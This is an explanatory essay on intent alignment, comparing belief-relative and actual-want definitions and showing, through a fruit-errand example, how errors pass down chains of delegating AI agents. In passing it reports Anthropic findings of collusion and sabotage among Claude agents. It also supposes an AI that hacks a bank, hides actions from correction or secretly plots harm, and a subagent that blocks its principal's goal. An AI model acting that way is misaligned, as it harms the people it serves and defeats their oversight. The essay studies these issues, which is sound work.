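# Intent alignment defined by an agent's beliefs, and how errors pass down chains of AI agents

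## Intent alignment and chains of AI agents

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what people want from them. One of the most common senses of "alignment" is *intent alignment*, which an AI has if it tries to do what the person it works for wants. People usually apply the term to one person and one AI. By 2026, though, many AI systems work as agents that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line, and an agent often passes part of its task to another agent. If the first agent has misunderstood the person, the second may faithfully carry out the misunderstanding. Whether such mistakes pile up as instructions pass from agent to agent, and whether a different definition of alignment would get rid of them, depends on exactly what the definition requires of an agent.

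### Christiano's definition

The best-known definition comes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, whose *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) calls an AI, A, aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". The key word is "trying". Christiano compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who works as hard as possible to do what H wants. Such an assistant can still misread an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or know too little about H to see that the side effect is bad.

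Suppose A thinks that H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but H really prefers oranges. Christiano counts A as aligned because his definition uses what philosophers of language call the *de dicto* reading of "A is trying to do what H wants". On that reading the sentence is true, because A aims to do whatever H wants and apples are A's guess at what that is. On the *de re* reading, the sentence means that A is trying to get the thing H in fact wants, which is oranges, so it is false.

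Christiano leaves the mistake out of his definition because he uses "alignment" to describe the assistant's motives. An assistant who learned everything about H would become a better assistant without becoming a more aligned one. He grants that a broader definition would be defensible, but thinks it would include many problems that are much less urgent and that probably need quite different techniques. One can accept the distinction and still dispute these research priorities. For instance, the distinction treats helping people work out what they value as a problem of knowledge, and it is not obvious that this problem can wait.

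Under this definition, trying to do what H wants includes asking questions when H would want A to ask. A should therefore decide whether to call H about the fruit by estimating how much the choice matters to H, how sure A already is, and how annoying the call would be. Those estimates can also be wrong, and an A that is confident about the apples will see little reason to call.

### Belief, evidence and fact

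Moral philosophers have long had to deal with people who act well on false information, and Derek Parfit distinguished several senses of "wrong" to do so. According to *not knowing everything that matters* in The Philosophers' Magazine, an act is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong if the agent's beliefs about the facts were true. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong if the things that the available evidence gives the agent decisive reason to believe were true. It is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong if the agent knew all the morally relevant facts. Parfit advised using all these senses, because people who confuse them disagree needlessly.

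The same cut works for alignment. Call whoever an agent acts for its *principal*.

- On a *belief-relative definition*, an agent is aligned if it acts on its own beliefs about what its principal wants, true or false. The assistant who buys apples passes, even if the belief about apples was a careless guess.
- On an *evidence-relative definition*, an agent is aligned if it acts on what its evidence supports about its principal's wants. If H's last ten shopping lists say "oranges" and the assistant has them to hand, buying apples fails the test.
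- On an *actual-want definition*, an agent is aligned only if what it tries to bring about is what its principal in fact wants. The assistant who buys apples fails, even if H wrote "apples" on the list by a slip of the pen.

Christiano's *de dicto* reading is the belief-relative definition, and the *de re* reading, which he sets aside, is the actual-want definition. The two definitions lead to different conclusions in some odd cases, as a few versions of the errand show. H wants oranges in every version.

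| The errand | Belief-relative | Evidence-relative | Actual-want |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H's old lists say "oranges"; A forgets them and goes for apples | aligned | not aligned | not aligned |
| H writes "apples" by mistake; A believes the note and goes for apples | aligned | aligned | not aligned |
| H writes "apples" by mistake; A misreads it as "oranges" and goes for oranges | aligned | not aligned | aligned |
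| H writes "oranges"; A goes for oranges, but the shop has sold out | aligned | aligned | aligned |

The sold-out shop shows how an actual-want definition differs from a definition by results. Some people define alignment by results. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) lists, among the current uses of the term, one on which an AI is aligned "if it does that which we want it to do", so that alignment amounts to carrying out tasks reliably. If A came home empty-handed because the shop had sold out, it would fail that test even though its aims were not at fault.

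*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out a related confusion about the word "misalignment", which sometimes means departure from an intended target and sometimes means harmful outcomes, whatever the target was. The paper argues for judging alignment against a target fixed in advance, because a target reconstructed from the consequences can be made to fit almost anything. In the errand example, H therefore has to want oranges before A sets out. If H's wish were inferred from a later complaint, any fruit A brought could be counted as wrong.

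### Sending someone else for the fruit

Suppose H wants oranges, but A believes that H wants apples. A tells another AI, B, to buy apples, and B buys them.

This is the smallest *delegation chain*, a sequence of agents in which each gives the next its task. H is the *human principal* at its head, A is an *intermediary*, B is a *subagent*, and the point at which A states the task for B is a *handover*. A asked for apples, and B correctly believed that A wanted apples. B can therefore be fully aligned with A and still bring H the wrong fruit. B acts on a mistake about H because A made it, so the mistake is an *inherited error*.

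B is also less able than A to catch the error. A could have called H or reread what H wrote, but B may never have seen anything H wrote.

That is the ordinary situation in working systems. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in March that coding agents now widely support subagents. A main model, the orchestrator, splits up a request and writes a prompt for each subagent. According to developer documentation from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a subagent normally starts without the conversation between the person and the main agent. The main agent passes down only the prompt, and only the subagent's final message comes back. The exception is a *fork*, a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation. Subagents can start their own subagents, although OpenAI's *Subagents*, the documentation for its coding agent Codex, gives a default limit of one level, which users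 can raise.

So a subagent usually sees only the orchestrator's wording of the original request. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, built a search system of this kind and asked it for the release years of books. The orchestrator mistook one of the books, *The Calamity Club*, for a film, and told the subagent to find the release year of the most notable film or short film with exactly that title. The subagent had only this wording, with no list of books to check it against.

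A fork would have had the user's own words, but also the intermediary's conclusions. *The Delegation Danger Band* (Hu, 2026) studies forks whose inherited conversation contains a conclusion that the parent has since dropped. A subagent that relies on the old conclusion acts wrongly even when the right answer is in the evidence it can see, and in Hu's experiments inheriting the full conversation harmed some of the smaller models. Giving B the whole conversation therefore lets B notice A's mistake but doesn't guarantee that it will.

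Chains can also be very wide. In an experiment at Anthropic, described in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026), 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering. The researchers had one lead agent divide up the problem and assign the pieces to the other 999. They told these helpers to wait for assignments from the lead and to ask it about anything they did not understand. All but one of the agents thus got their work from another AI and took their questions to it.

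Proving theorems is an easy case for such a team. The researchers had supplied the 60 statements to prove, and a grader checked the proofs, so the lead had little room to misunderstand what anyone wanted. A request to plan a holiday or negotiate a lease comes with no such grader. The share of work that passes between AIs may well grow. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) raises the possibility that interactions among agents will outnumber both those among people and those between people and agents.

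### Why it matters whether alignment carries over

A relation is *transitive* if it carries over from one pair to the next. "Taller than" is transitive: if Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cem, then Ann is taller than Cem. "Is a friend of" is not. Write Al(X, Y) for "X is aligned with Y". Alignment is transitive if

Al(B, A) and Al(A, H) together imply Al(B, H).

If alignment were transitive, it would carry down chains of any length. Suppose H instructs A₁, A₁ instructs A₂, and so on down to Aₙ, with each agent aligned with the one just above it. A₁ is then aligned with H, A₂ is aligned with A₁ and therefore with H, and the same step repeats down to Aₙ. A developer would need only n checks, one for each neighbouring pair, and only the first would involve H. Anyone who could build an AI that was reliably aligned with whoever instructed it could then build aligned chains without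 further alignment work.

Without transitivity, checking that each agent is aligned with its neighbour does not guarantee that the agent at the bottom of the chain is aligned with H. Somebody has to compare that agent with H directly, and H may be five handovers away and unaware that the agent exists.

This matters to a wider debate about the future of human influence. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and other researchers argued that people could lose their influence over the world gradually, and perhaps permanently, without any sudden jump in what AI can do and without any AI turning against them. They call this *gradual disempowerment*. Part of the worry is that if most people's work loses all economic value, companies and governments will have less reason to heed them.

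Some people hope that intent-aligned AIs would prevent this. Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, suggests giving every person an AI representative that advises them and directly pursues their interests. If the representatives were aligned and competitive, and arrived before people had lost their power, this "would resolve most of these concerns". People could invest their wealth as well as anyone else, and their representatives would warn them when shareholders were losing control of a company or voters were losing control of a democracy. Greenblatt presents all this as quick guesses after about an hour and a half of work, so it is a clear statement of the hope without a detailed argument for it.

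Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, doubts that giving people their own AI representatives is enough. Corporations and states will have AIs as well, and can pay for stronger ones. Someone who sues a large company today faces a better legal team, but the team is made of people, and a person can sometimes outthink them. Kulveit expects that a cheap personal model would lose to a corporate model with vast computing power. Equal models would not remove the problem, because a corporation's AIs can share information and act together, while millions of personal AIs with different aims would struggle to coordinate. Kulveit still thinks personal representatives would help at the margin, but also wants institutions, something like a state aligned with empowering its citizens.

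This objection is that even if each representative is aligned with its person, that might not be enough. Delegation raises an earlier doubt, about whether all the AIs acting for that person would be aligned. A representative that managed someone's savings, watched the companies they had shares in and kept up with new laws would presumably hand much of that work to subagents. The person's intent-aligned AI would then sit at the top of a large tree of agents, and the hope has to hold for the AIs below it, which take their orders from other AIs. Some inherited errors don't reduce anyone's influence. H, for example, can look in the bag, see apples and complain. The errors that matter for this debate are those that people don't notice, or that keep pushing in the same direction.

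### What to hold fixed

To separate honest error from the other things that can go wrong in a chain of agents, we can assume that every agent is sincere, meaning that none of them lies, hides an aim or only pretends to help. This assumption doesn't always hold for real agents. Anthropic found collusion and sabotage, as well as plain failures to coordinate, in its own experiments with groups of Claude agents.

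Suppose also that H wants oranges specifically, not just any fruit, and that each AI principal wants something equally definite from its subagent. This is a generous assumption. Christiano calls the phrase "what H wants" even more problematic than "trying", and concedes that it is unclear how to apply words like "intention" and "motive" to an AI. We cannot simply infer a system's motives from the objective its developers trained it on. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to say that people are trying to maximise it.

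Finally, suppose that each subagent is aligned with the agent that instructs it. In the apple errand, A and B both have good motives, and the only error in the chain is a mistaken belief about fruit. Christiano notes that a well-meaning AI might also make the mistake of building an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. That would break the chain differently, because the second AI would have the wrong motives.

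## Why a faithful subagent can serve its AI principal's mistake

To test whether intent alignment carries down a chain, we can write the belief-relative definition as a relation between any two agents:

X serves Y if X acts to bring about what X believes Y wants.

This leaves "acts to bring about" undefined. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) noted that nobody then knew how to express mathematically what it means for an AI to be trying to do something. But transitivity depends mostly on the agents' beliefs, so a rough idea of the phrase's meaning is enough to start with.

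Write aim(X) for what X acts to bring about, want(Y) for what Y in fact wants, and bel(X, Y) for what X believes Y wants. Then

Al(X, Y) holds when aim(X) = bel(X, Y).

In the fruit errand, H wants oranges, but A believes H wants apples and aims to get apples, so A is aligned with H. B believes A wants apples and also aims to get them, so B is aligned with A.

The two premises don't imply that B is also aligned with H. That would require aim(B) to equal bel(B, H), which appears in neither premise. The premises specify what A thinks about H and what B thinks about A, but not what B thinks about H, if anything.

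The same facts settle which fruit H gets. If B reads A correctly, then

aim(B) = bel(B, A) = want(A) = bel(A, H).

B aims for what A believes H wants. In a longer chain where every agent reads the one above it correctly, the last agent still aims for what the first agent believes H wants. If the first agent is mistaken, the last agent inherits that mistake, but the agents in between add no new ones.

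B's own belief about H therefore doesn't change which fruit H gets, as long as B does what A asks. It only affects whether B counts as aligned with H. The table gives all the combinations when H wants oranges.

| What B believes about H | A thinks H wants apples | A thinks H wants oranges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | B not aligned with H; H gets apples | B not aligned with H; H gets oranges |
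| H wants oranges | B not aligned with H; H gets apples | B aligned with H; H gets oranges |
| H wants apples | B aligned with H; H gets apples | B not aligned with H; H gets oranges |

In the bottom row, B is aligned with H exactly when H gets the wrong fruit.

### Three things B might believe about H

Suppose first that B has never heard of H. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), a study of how AI agents pass on risky tasks, uses a set-up with this structure. A principal agent receives the task and can refuse it, handle it alone, forward it unchanged, or forward an altered version, for example by splitting it up, leaving out sensitive context or rewording its purpose. Like B, the subordinate agent doesn't know the original request. It sees only the instruction it receives, without the principal's reasoning. The researchers usually put the principal under pressure to perform, so the experiment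 covers more than honest error.

This B has never heard of H, so bel(B, H) has no value and B's aim cannot match it. By this definition, B isn't aligned with H. Christiano suggests in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* that if an assistant can't recognise or communicate with H, it may not be meaningful to ask whether the two are aligned. Transitivity fails either way, because it requires B to be aligned with H.

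Now suppose B knows that H wants oranges, perhaps because B once shopped for H directly. B still buys apples, because A wants apples. B is perfectly aligned with A, but it is the only agent in the chain that could have prevented the mistake.

Something like this could easily happen with real systems. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that an agent may be reluctant to challenge, change or reject a request from a person or another agent. It gives two likely reasons, sycophancy and a bias towards following instructions, neither of which requires B to wish H any harm.

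In the remaining case, B shares A's belief about H. B thinks H wants apples and buys them, so it counts as aligned with H. A is aligned with H, and B is aligned with both A and H, but H still gets apples. Even a developer who compared B directly with H would find nothing wrong under the belief-relative definition.

Strictly, B passes here only because the formula requires B's aim to match its belief about H, without requiring B to act for H's sake. B might regard H's supposed liking for apples as a coincidence. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a formal account of intention that can be used to distinguish these motives. The account is based on the agent's own beliefs about what causes what. Roughly, an outcome is a side effect if the agent would still act were that outcome guaranteed anyway, and intended if the agent would not. In one of the paper's examples, someone starts a fire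 that destroys another person's car. They would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so they did not intend to destroy it.

We can apply the same test to B by supposing that H is guaranteed to be satisfied whatever B does. If B would still go out for apples because A asked for them, then B intends to satisfy A, and satisfying H is a side effect. On this stricter reading, sharing A's belief isn't enough for B to be aligned with H. B also has to care whether H is satisfied, and being aligned with A doesn't guarantee that.

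Intent alignment differs from having the same goal, though the two are easy to confuse. A shared goal carries down a chain of agents. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith imagines an agent that wants to maximise the number of paper clips and builds a second agent with the same aim. By his definition, the second is fully aligned with the first as long as it keeps trying to maximise paper clips, even if the attempt backfires or kills the first. If the second built a third of the same kind, the third would share that aim too. An intent-aligned A instead acts on something like a hypothesis about what H wants, and Carlsmith thinks people sometimes overlook how this differs from sharing H's values. B's hypothesis is about what A wants. At each handover, the next agent has a new principal to form a hypothesis about, and it may no longer consider what the original principal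 wants.

### When B also misreads A

Even if B misunderstands A, it can still be aligned with A, because it acts on what it believes A wants. Suppose A sends B the shop's product number for apples, and B mistakes it for the number for pears. H then gets pears, which nobody in the chain thought H wanted, because two aligned agents each made an honest mistake.

B might just as easily think the number is the one for oranges. Then the two errors cancel and H gets the right fruit by luck, though B's motives are no better than when it brought pears.

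Such luck is rare if A and B are usually right. Suppose H wants oranges from a shop that sells only apples and oranges, A is wrong about what H wants 10% of the time, and B independently misreads A 10% of the time. H gets oranges on 82% of errands, because A and B are both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If A had gone alone, H would have got oranges 90% of the time. B's misreadings correct A's mistake on 1% of errands but introduce a mistake on 9%.

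With more kinds of fruit in the shop, B's misreading is even less likely to correct A's mistake. If the shop sells eleven kinds, and B is equally likely to mistake A's choice for any of the other ten, only one double mistake in ten ends in oranges. Even in the two-fruit shop, B's occasional misreadings improve H's chances only if A is wrong more than half the time, in which case A's errors are the bigger problem.

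When errors cancel out, it can even seem better for an agent to have bad aims. Carlsmith describes an AI that tries to make money on the stock market but is mistaken about whether a share will rise or fall. If we hold its false beliefs fixed, we would prefer it to be trying to *lose* money. Carlsmith credits the point to Christiano. Similarly, given what A believes, H would do better in the two-fruit shop if A were trying to annoy H.

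Carlsmith still calls the well-meaning trader aligned. He thinks this probably depends on a common-sense view of the combination of objectives and capabilities we ultimately have in mind, and adds that a perfect definition is hard to find. That view seems right for a chain of agents. H has no reason to want a spiteful intermediary, because it would ruin every task on which its beliefs were true.

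### What A really wants

A good objection is that this argument assumes A wants apples, when A has no interest in apples for their own sake. A wants H to have what H wants, and would have asked for oranges if it had known H wanted them. A subagent that understood A would therefore correct the mistake, and one that knew H wanted oranges but brought apples anyway would fail both A and H.

This works as a claim about the relation. Suppose A's deeper want is for H to get what H wants, and B knows it. B then serves A by acting on its own best estimate of H's wants, so aim(B) = bel(B, H), which is the condition for B to be aligned with H. This restores transitivity for a chain of any length in which each agent knows that the one above it is ultimately acting for H.

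Christiano's use of "want" leans towards this reading. In a 2018 discussion of his definition with Wei Dai, who writes on AI safety and philosophy, he explained that he means a hard-to-define idealisation of what someone wants. He also thought it would be normal English to say that a helper had made a mistake if it failed to mention something that would totally change the person's view of what they wanted. *Position* (2024), a review of research on human-AI alignment, lists a similar target called "informed preferences", meaning what a person would want the agent to do if they were rational and informed. It notes a drawback, which is that researchers would have to apply some corrective filter to the preferences they observe.

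In a delegation chain, B would have to apply the filter to A. It needs to know a fair amount to do that.

B has to know that the apples are a means to something else. It can't tell this from the instruction "Buy apples", since A might be making cider. If B thinks the apples are what A ultimately wants, it will buy them no matter how much it cares about A.

B also needs evidence about H that doesn't come from A. Suppose B has none, but knows that A is shopping for someone. B sincerely asks itself what that person wants. Its only clue is A's order, so it reasonably concludes that the person wants apples. B now shares A's belief about H and acts on it. The objection has restored the relation, but B still brings apples.

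The subagent in the book search by Stojanovska and colleagues could have been in this position. It might have guessed that a user was waiting for a release year, but it could not have inferred from this that the "film" it was looking for was a book.

Finally, B needs some reason to trust its own evidence over A's. Suppose B has an old shopping list of H's that says "oranges", but A asks for apples. A may have misunderstood H, or H may have changed their mind this morning and told A. If H did change their mind, B spoils a correct errand by overriding the order. The same danger appears in the bottom right cell of the table, where A is right about the oranges and B is wrong. An obedient B brings oranges, while a B that acts on its own view of A's deeper aim brings apples. Understanding A's purpose helps H when B is better informed than A, but can hurt H when B is worse informed.

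*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) shows formally that a principal willing to delegate *any* decision to an agent must trust the agent's beliefs totally, even when the two share the same values, face the same problems, and differ only in their beliefs. Once B adopts A's deeper aim, A and B are much like this pair, since both want H to be satisfied and they disagree only about how. A would need total trust in B to let it override any instruction. Letting B correct only fruit orders presumably requires much less trust. B can also check with A before acting, though it would have to weigh whether asking is worth the trouble.

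A might try to supply the missing knowledge by writing B a longer prompt. Dai gave a reason to doubt that this would be easy in his 2018 criticism of *amplification*, Christiano's plan to build capable AI by breaking tasks into small pieces and giving each to an assistant that sees little else. Dai argued that working out what a user wants depends on background knowledge about people, a way to model this user, and judgement about how to balance different concerns. People can't easily put much of this into words. An assistant that handles only fragments would therefore tend to be too literal, and would misread instructions without realising it.

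Today's language models apply a lot of general knowledge about people even to a one-line task, which partly addresses Dai's worry. But that knowledge may not include which fruit H likes.

### How large an error may be

Dai wanted to know whether an agent would still count as aligned if its mistake about the user were much worse than buying the wrong fruit. His discussion with Christiano took place in the comments on Dai's criticism of amplification and led Christiano to write *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*.

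In one of Dai's examples, he asks an AI to make some money, and it hacks into his bank undetectably because it doesn't know this is against his morals. Christiano called this a failure of competence. He would have judged it differently if the AI had hidden the hack *because* it knew Dai would otherwise correct it.

Christiano raised a more serious case, mindcrime, which is the creation of suffering minds inside a computer, for instance in a simulation. He said an AI might not recognise that this matters morally, and so might destroy value by making the wrong decision. Dai asked whether that would violate alignment, and gave the example of an AI that infers what its user wants with a hand-written procedure. The procedure usually works well, but it misses the user's objection to mindcrime. Dai assumed that Christiano would call this AI aligned, but thought there must be some types or severities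 of error for which he would not. For a sharper standard, Dai suggested measuring what share of the greatest feasible value an AI would achieve with unlimited computing power, so that an AI that achieved X% would be X% aligned.

Christiano replied that he had no formal definition. No AI will know every relevant fact about our preferences, he argued, so everyone who talks about aligned AI must have some milder standard in mind, such as reasonably weighing the value of learning more against the trouble of asking. He thought nobody had yet stated a convincing standard, and that there might not be a sharp line between success and failure.

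He didn't like the percentage because the share of value an AI achieves depends on many things besides alignment, such as whether a physics experiment accidentally destroys the world. Unlimited computing power would also remove the difficulty they had been discussing, that a real AI has an imperfect model of its user.

When pressed on the mindcrime case, Christiano said that the AI was aligned and had made a moral error. He contrasted it with an AI that secretly plots to kill everyone. That AI isn't trying to do what you want, as its secrecy shows: "It knows that you don't want it to kill everyone". He accepted that an AI could in principle kill everyone by mistake while trying to do what its user wanted, and he thought any sensible definition of alignment would have to allow for that.

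Christiano judges whether an agent is aligned by what it knows and is trying to do, so no error is large enough by itself to make it misaligned. But he also hoped that an AI that didn't resist correction could improve from a merely adequate starting point, which requires that its mistakes not be too severe.

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute included the scale of harm in his definition. He described the alignment problem as using advanced AI to do at least some ambitious things without inadvertently causing anything its operators would consider terrible. On his view, if the developers made a moral error but got alignment right, the error shouldn't automatically lead to catastrophe. The bank-hacking AI might meet this definition, depending on the damage, but an AI that killed everyone by mistake would not.

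Christiano's line is the more natural one for describing motives. But in a chain, the less B knows about H, the more it can harm H without knowingly acting against H's wishes. An intermediary that leaves H out of its instructions therefore makes its subagents' motives look better without making anyone safer.

Dai's worry partly applies to A. On Christiano's account, an aligned AI tries to figure out what the right thing is. If H has complained about apples five times and A still brings home apples, it is hard to say that A is trying, even though the stakes are low. But H complains to A, so the complaints don't show whether B would have learned from them.

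### Groups of aligned agents

Most recent writing on alignment in groups of agents deals with other ways a group can go wrong. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, says that many safety properties of individual agents fail to carry over to the group. One example, which he credits to Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, is that agents which are each corrigible, meaning roughly that they accept correction, can be incorrigible together. Anthropic (2026) found that teams of AI agents working towards a common goal reached less ethical but more effective solutions than single agents, even though each member had gone through alignment training.

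Both findings are reasons not to judge a group by its members, but neither shows the effect of inherited error on its own. In the errand, A and B behave ethically and would accept correction from anyone who noticed the apples.

*The Inter-Agent Facet of AI Alignment* comes closer, because it asks whether intent alignment covers the whole "chain of command" from a programmer's intentions to an agent's effect on the world. It concludes that intent alignment and robust capabilities cover the chain only up to the agent's actions, and it adds another aspect of alignment for how those actions interact with other agents' actions. The apple mistake occurs before B acts, when A forms its belief about H.

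*Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* uses simulations to argue that multi-agent systems in businesses "launder uncertainty". This could easily happen when A hands the errand to B. A may be only 60% sure that H wants apples but simply tell B to buy apples, so B has no way to know how unsure A was.

Christiano had already accepted the general point in 2018. Dai asked how an aligned person could end up training an unaligned AI through a misunderstanding. Christiano answered that a "giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned", and that nothing automatically preserves alignment when many assistants' work is combined. He hoped to show that amplification preserves it from one step to the next, but said the argument wasn't trivial. Dai took this to mean that alignment alone wouldn't survive the process, but that alignment combined with some other, still unknown property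 might survive. Christiano replied that they could either strengthen the property they wanted to pass on or change how amplification was structured.

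## Definitions tied to what the person actually wants

Belief-relative alignment fails to carry down a chain because each handover gives the next agent a new principal to form beliefs about. One repair is to leave beliefs out and use the actual-want definition:

Al(X, Y) holds when aim(X) = want(Y).

This kind of alignment is transitive. Suppose A aims at what H wants, B aims at what A wants, and what A wants from B is the very thing A is aiming at. Then

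aim(B) = want(A) = aim(A) = want(H),

so B is aligned with H. If H wants oranges, A aims at oranges and wants oranges from B, and B aims at oranges. B may never have heard of H. Each further agent only adds further equals signs, so the result holds for chains of any length.

An agent can be aligned with a person even if their aims aren't identical. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider et al., 2020) defines alignment formally for agents with a *reward function*, which scores how good each state of the world is. A rational robot is exactly aligned with a human if every way of acting that is best by the robot's reward function is also best by the human's. The robot can therefore be pickier than the human. If H is happy with any oranges, A wants navel oranges and B wants small navel oranges, then whatever suits B suits A, and whatever suits A suits H. An agent with no preferences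 fails the test, because apples would suit it just as well as oranges.

This definition applies to one environment at a time, so an agent can be aligned in one and misaligned in another. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, describe an agent that has learned its user's first choice correctly but has swapped the second and third. Say H prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples, while A ranks apples above pears. While the shop has oranges, A and H both choose them. Once they sell out, A chooses apples, the fruit H likes least, and a faithful B does the same. So if a developer tests A against H in a well-stocked shop and B against A in one without oranges, the two results together don't show that B is aligned with H.

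Gleave and colleagues avoid this by calling two reward functions equivalent only if any difference between them comes from scale or from adjustments that never change which behaviour is best. Equivalent functions favour the same behaviour however the environment responds to the agent's actions, and the researchers prove that this equivalence is transitive. But for A's reward function to be equivalent to H's, A would need to know much more about H than H's favourite fruit.

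### When A is mistaken

In the original errand, H wants oranges but A aims for apples. A isn't aligned with H under the actual-want definition, so one of the two premises of the rule that alignment carries down the chain is false. The rule is still true, but it doesn't apply, and B brings apples as before.

Defining alignment by what H actually wants does help to locate the fault. If B aims at exactly what A aims at, then B is aligned with H if and only if A is. Under the belief-relative definition, a developer could check and approve every neighbouring pair and still find apples in the bag, whereas under the actual-want definition the first pair fails. But to discover that failure, someone has to know what H wants and what A is aiming at, because A's good motives are no longer enough to show that A is aligned.

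Brown and colleagues studied how hard such a check would be. They wanted a short set of questions that a human could put to any robot. They proved that a short test can establish exact alignment if the robot is rational, weighs the same features of the world as the human, and answers questions about its rewards or about which courses of action it prefers. Asking only what it would do in each situation can't establish exact alignment. The proof also assumes that the tester can write down their own reward function, which H could do for "oranges" but few people could do for everything they want from a holiday. For people who can't, the researchers offer an approximate test.

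### When A asks for a means

The proof assumed that A wants B to aim at the same thing A does. But intermediaries often want something else from their subagents, because they split a task into parts.

Suppose H wants fresh orange juice and A knows it. A believes that H owns a juicer, so it sends B for a bag of oranges. A aims at what H wants, and B aims at what A wants from it, but H gets no juice because H gave the juicer away last year. In symbols, the chain of equalities fails between aim(A), which is juice, and want(A), which is the oranges A wants from B.

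Widening the definition so that B must aim at whatever A ultimately wants would make it depend on beliefs again, and the actual-want definition was supposed to remove that dependence.

Another danger of passing down a means is that B may pursue it past the point where it helps. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that an agent can do very badly if it values a means even slightly for its own sake. Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in an ordinary state, where the reward is 0. From there it can reach an intermediate state, with a reward of −1, and then a goal state, with a large reward, say 100. It then returns to the ordinary state. If leaving the ordinary state takes 100 steps on average, a full round takes about 102 steps and gives a total reward of 99, or just under 1 per step.

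The agent might instead have a slightly wrong reward function, which gives a reward of 5 for each step in the intermediate state. Under this function, a full round earns only about 1 per step, so the agent stays in the intermediate state forever. Under the true reward function, it loses 1 on every step, which is the worst possible result.

A subagent could get stuck in the same way. Suppose A wants H to have juice every morning and tells B to keep the kitchen stocked with oranges. If B cares only about the stock, it has a reason to stop anyone from squeezing them.

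Marklund and colleagues discuss AIs that learn from human choices, so their argument also applies to A. Alice may pick vegetables over ice cream because she likes the taste, or she may dislike it but want to be healthy. A common learning method assumes that people choose what they enjoy at the time. When people are looking ahead, the method can mistake a promising situation for one that is good in itself. An intermediary that learned about H this way could already be treating a means as H's goal before it delegated anything.

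### Alignment within a tolerance

Few agents will match their principals' wants exactly, so a practical definition has to allow some error. This also breaks transitivity.

Suppose H wants a punch that is 50% orange juice, and we call an agent aligned if its aim is within 10 percentage points of what its principal wants. H's agent A aims at 58%, 8 points too high. A's agent B slightly misreads A and aims at 66%, 8 points above what A wants. Each agent is aligned with its own principal, but B is 16 points away from what H wants, so it is not aligned with H. This is the worst case, because by the *triangle inequality* the distance from H to B can't be greater than the distance from H to A plus the distance from A to B. If B had erred by the same amount in the other direction, it would have aimed at 50%, as H wanted. Over many handovers, the total error depends largely on whether the individual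 errors tend to point the same way.

The bound of 0.16 holds because everyone judges the punch on the same scale. The outcome can be much worse if each principal judges errors by its own standard, as in Brown and colleagues' approximate definition. Under that definition, an agent is aligned within a given tolerance if the loss it causes its principal, measured by the principal's own reward function, is no greater than that tolerance.

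Suppose H gives oranges a score of 1 and nuts a score of −100, because H is allergic to nuts. A doesn't know about the allergy and gives oranges 1 and nuts 0.95. Acting alone, A buys oranges, and H loses nothing. If B acts for A, it finds the nuts first and brings those, and A loses only 0.05 by its own scores. Both agents are within a tolerance of 0.1, but H is worse off by 101.

To get a bound, we have to compare the reward functions themselves. Gleave and colleagues devised a distance for this, called EPIC, which runs from 0 to 1 and satisfies the triangle inequality. They point out that this inequality can save effort when the true reward is hard to consult. Researchers can build a stand-in that is easier to consult, measure its distance from the true reward once, and compare everything else with the stand-in. An intermediary A can play this role, so H can judge B by comparing it with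 A, provided someone has measured how far A is from H.

Gleave and colleagues prove that H's loss is at most the distance between the reward functions times a multiplier, but the multiplier can be large. Suppose the reward at every step is plus or minus 1, and each step counts for 10% less than the one before. A whole run is then worth between −10 and 10, so the most anyone can lose is 20. The multiplier in their theorem is at least 160 here, so a distance of 0.08 guarantees, at best, a loss of no more than 12.8. After two handovers, with a distance of 0.16, the limit is at least 25.6. That is more than the largest possible loss, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything useful, although the actual loss might be tiny.

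The choice of distance also matters. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, note that ordinary straight-line distance is useless here. Multiplying all of H's scores by a thousand gives a function that ranks everything the same way but is very far from the original. A function with tiny scores is very close to its own negative, which ranks everything the opposite way. Their alternative removes the differences that don't affect preferences, rescales both functions to a standard size, and then measures the gap. They prove that a small gap rules out a large loss, and that a large gap means a large loss is possible. They also show that EPIC gives neither guarantee for the worst case as they define it. But their measure depends on how the environment works, so someone would have to recompute it for each new setting.

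How much error is tolerable depends on how much the principal delegates. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* considers agents whose values differ from their principal's. For a principal to be willing to delegate every possible decision, the agent must prefer one act to another whenever the principal would after learning the agent's beliefs and values, which comes close to requiring perfect alignment. For a limited set of decisions, an agent with somewhat different values can be worth using because it knows more or can do more. For example, people use financial advisers even though they would rather not pay the fees.

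### Facts the agent doesn't have

A more basic worry about actual-want definitions is that an agent can't act on facts it doesn't know. Moral philosophers have argued about this for decades, often using a case Frank Jackson made well known. Mason (2013) sets out the case and the replies to it in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*.

Jill is a doctor who can choose from three drugs to treat a patient's minor but not trivial skin complaint. The first will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it completely. Of the other two, one would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, and Jill has no way to tell which is which. Jackson thinks it is clear that she should prescribe the first drug. Objectivists hold that the right act is the one that would in fact turn out best, so they have to say that prescribing the cure is right.

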